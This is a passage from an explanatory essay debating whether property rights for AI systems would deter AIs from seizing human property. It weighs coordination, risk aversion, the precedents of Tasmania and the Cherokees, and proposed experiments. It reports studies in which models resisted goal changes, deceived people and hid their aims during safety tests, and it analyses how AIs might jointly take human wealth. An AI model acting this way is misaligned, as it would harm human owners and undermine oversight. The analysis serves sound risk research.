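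One system might also leave all the others behind within months. Assadi discusses a model in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AI systems that improve AI software set off an explosion in ability, and if it is below 1, progress fades. He thinks there is about a half chance that r has recently been above 1. But he puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent, because researchers could not get many more chips or much new data from the outside world during one. He accepts that property rights would give little protection against an AI that could run an economy alone.

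This possibility accounts for much of the danger he sees even if governments adopt his proposal. He told AXRP that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be around 5 to 10 per cent with the proposal, and perhaps twice that without it. These are personal guesses, and they imply that AI property rights would roughly halve the risk.

### Taking once and then stopping

AI systems might agree to seize human property and then never seize anything again. If everyone believed the agreement, p would be close to zero. Filan thinks AI systems could make such agreements more easily than people can, because they could check how a partner was trained, recognise copies of themselves and perhaps simulate how another system would behave.

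Assadi replies that rational parties can still fail to agree, because each may hide what it knows and none can easily commit to its future behaviour. Sharing their code would help AI systems only a little, since neural networks are hard to interpret even for the systems that run on them. The parties could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI designed to enforce the agreement, but one of them might hide a weakness in it. Assadi expects AI systems to coordinate better than people do, but still to have to judge one another by past behaviour.

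His argument requires AI systems to coordinate well enough to defend property and punish thieves, but not well enough to plan a single seizure of human property and trust one another afterwards. Nobody knows how well future systems will coordinate. Salib and Goldstein worry most about copies, since a large population of identical systems could easily act together. They would therefore deny AI systems any right to reproduce.

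Imperfect coordination has a drawback for people too. Filan imagines that each AI system has a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to take something from people. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one attempt is 39 per cent with 100 systems and more than 99 per cent with 1,000. One successful theft might encourage others. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but suggests that AI systems might police one another to stop theft from spreading.

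A partial seizure would be easier to agree on. In the invented example, taking only half of the 5 per cent human share increases each taker's wealth by about 2.6 per cent. If the precedent also puts only half of the taker's own wealth at risk, a chance of about 5 per cent of losing that half still cancels the gain, so the deterrent is roughly as strong as before. But people and weaker systems might resist less if only half were taken.

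AI systems that could vote might be able to take human property without breaking the law. Critics suggest that they could tax land or other property so heavily that people could not afford to live. Such a tax would also hit AI landowners, unless the AI voters designed it to fall mainly on what people own. A lawful tax might alarm other owners less than an open seizure. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote, and they warn that political rights mostly affect how existing wealth is divided.

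### Many wary owners

Supporters of Assadi's conclusion also argue more generally that secure property is an equilibrium, an arrangement that no party can improve on by changing only its own behaviour. It can last among many parties if none of them knows who will be strong later, and if they either dislike risk or gain from investing and trading. A group that could profit from robbing a weaker one may hold back because a third group could do the same to it. Other Americans could outvote the Amish, for instance, but let them keep their farms.

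Dislike of risk greatly changes the earlier calculation. Suppose that a system values every doubling of its wealth equally and that a later seizure would leave it with a tenth of what it had by then. If humans own 5 per cent, a 2.2 per cent chance of such a loss deters it from taking their property, and if they own half, a 30 per cent chance does. A system that cared only about its average wealth would be deterred only by chances of 5.6 and 56 per cent. The argument is much stronger for cautious systems, but how cautious AI systems are will depend on developers and competition.

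Lasting trade is a stable equilibrium in Salib and Goldstein's final model, but so is mutual attack, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack. A world where only AI systems own property might also be stable. It is therefore easier to show that respect for human property could last than to show that AI systems would settle on it.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* ties the remaining uncertainty to why majorities leave minorities alone today. The same protection might continue among robots if it comes from how legal institutions work, but might not if it depends on empathy or conformity, which are human traits. The Amish example fits both explanations.

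### Settlers and the people they dispossessed

Writers who fear AI often cite societies that used better weapons to conquer weaker ones and take their land. Assadi answers that conquerors have taken everything less often than these writers suppose. In his account, some Indian princes kept their estates throughout British rule, and the Spanish gave the Aztec royal family noble rank. Those conquerors needed local rulers to help them govern, as the Germans needed French managers, but AI systems that could run everything themselves would not need human help.

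Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which settlers may have gained by taking everything. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many skills. By the time Europeans arrived around 1800, he says, the islanders had poor canoes and may have been unable to fish or light fires, though scholars dispute some of this. They had no central authority for the settlers to negotiate with. Settlers and Tasmanians killed one another in scattered fighting until few islanders were left, and the authorities moved the survivors to a penal colony, where most died. The settlers took the land, though descendants of the first Tasmanians still live on the island.

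Assadi thinks AI will be different for two reasons. The gap in ability between the settlers and the Tasmanians was enormous from their first meeting, whereas AI systems would develop gradually among people. The settlers and the Tasmanians had also never shared a system of property. Filan observes that the gap between people and AI systems could eventually become just as wide. Assadi agrees, but expects people and AI systems to have shared the same laws for a long time by then.

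The Cherokees are a harder case for him, because they had done much of what he recommends. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needed less land, and give up most of the rest in sales that Assadi describes as partly forced. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and under President Andrew Jackson the United States broke its treaties with them and expelled them to what is now Oklahoma.

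Assadi blames racism and weak policing, and argues that the expulsion was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises, which made later wars longer and more expensive. The precedent he describes alarmed the people who had most reason to think they were next. White landowners did not conclude that their own farms were in danger, and the United States went on protecting their property. A seizure of human property would frighten ageing AI systems if they saw themselves as more like the other tribes, but not if they saw themselves as more like the white landowners.

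Assadi thinks Jefferson's plan made economic sense, though he does not call it just. He also expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose property. His argument is therefore mainly a reason not to expect extinction or total seizure. It is less reassuring about partial losses, such as losing half of a pension fund.

### Why people take from animals

Critics of AI property rights argue that AI systems might treat people as people already treat wild animals. People want the land that wild animals live on but have little use for most animals' work. The animals cannot resist, and no group of owners defends them out of fear for its own property. The critics say human owners would be in the same position once AI systems no longer needed human workers.

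Assadi replies that people do not trade with animals because animals, unlike people, cannot understand offers or contracts. He borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, who suggests that ants could do useful work such as cleaning pipes if anyone could explain the job and the pay to them. Hanson similarly argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that strangers can live in peace if they are similar enough to use trade, contracts and law.

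Filan doubts that human contracts would be good enough, because AI systems might invent forms of cooperation as far beyond people as a company is beyond an ant. Assadi compares people in that world with a man who sells ice cream on a beach. He may never understand how Amazon organises its business, yet Amazon does not take his cart. But the man has a vote, and police and courts that Amazon does not control would defend him. The example supports Assadi only if people still have similar protections once AI systems do all the work.

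Filan then raises the case of pigs. They cannot sign contracts, but people can see that they do not want to die. If fear of a precedent were powerful, people who expect superior AI systems might spare pigs in the hope that AI systems would later spare humans. Filan believes that vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk, but still a minority. Assadi answers that animals do not themselves spare the weak. He also says that most people have never thought about AI systems judging their conduct, whereas AI systems would know from the start that successors were coming. Filan's impression of his colleagues' diets is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can foresee a stronger successor and still not change how they treat weaker beings.

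### Evidence from present AI systems

Assadi finds Claude's moral reasoning close to his own and thinks the model has something like affection for people. Filan responds that this is little evidence about Grok or Gemini, which other companies train to have different characters. Affection is also not the relevant test, because fear of setting a precedent is supposed to stop even AI systems that feel no affection for people from taking their property.

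Tests of whether AI systems hand over money would be more relevant to developers' incentive to build them. If an AI system could keep its wages, its developer might never recover the cost of training it. Assadi thinks developers could train current models to pay back most of their wages voluntarily, and that needing to train them this way would push companies to make AI systems reliable. Filan replies that developers who can do this could train a system to do whatever they want, which would leave little need for property rights. Assadi answers that later systems may drift from the first ones' values, and that people would want secure property before that happened. As a compromise, he suggests giving developers a fixed share of an AI system's earnings.

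Salib and Goldstein cite studies in which existing models resisted changes to their goals, deceived people when that served a goal, or hid their aims during safety tests. These results suggest that AI systems may come to have interests they want to protect, but give little evidence of whether those interests would lead a system to defend anybody else's property. The results also make good behaviour harder to interpret, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

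Researchers could test the reasoning more directly by giving AI agents savings in a simulated economy, including a group of owners who produce nothing, and letting the agents vote on taking that group's property. Some agents would learn that newer models were about to replace them, while others would expect to remain the best permanently. If Assadi is right, the agents facing replacement should vote against the seizure more often, especially when the idle owners hold only a small share. The experiment could also show whether copies of one model vote together and whether a promise never to repeat the seizure changes how agents vote.

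Even a clear result would not settle the question, because a model trained on human writing might repeat familiar arguments for property without depending on property itself, and agents with play money have nothing to lose. The experiment also could not show how much better future systems will be at coordinating, or whether they will expect to become obsolete. No model has yet owned savings that a successor could take, although developers already replace their models every few months.
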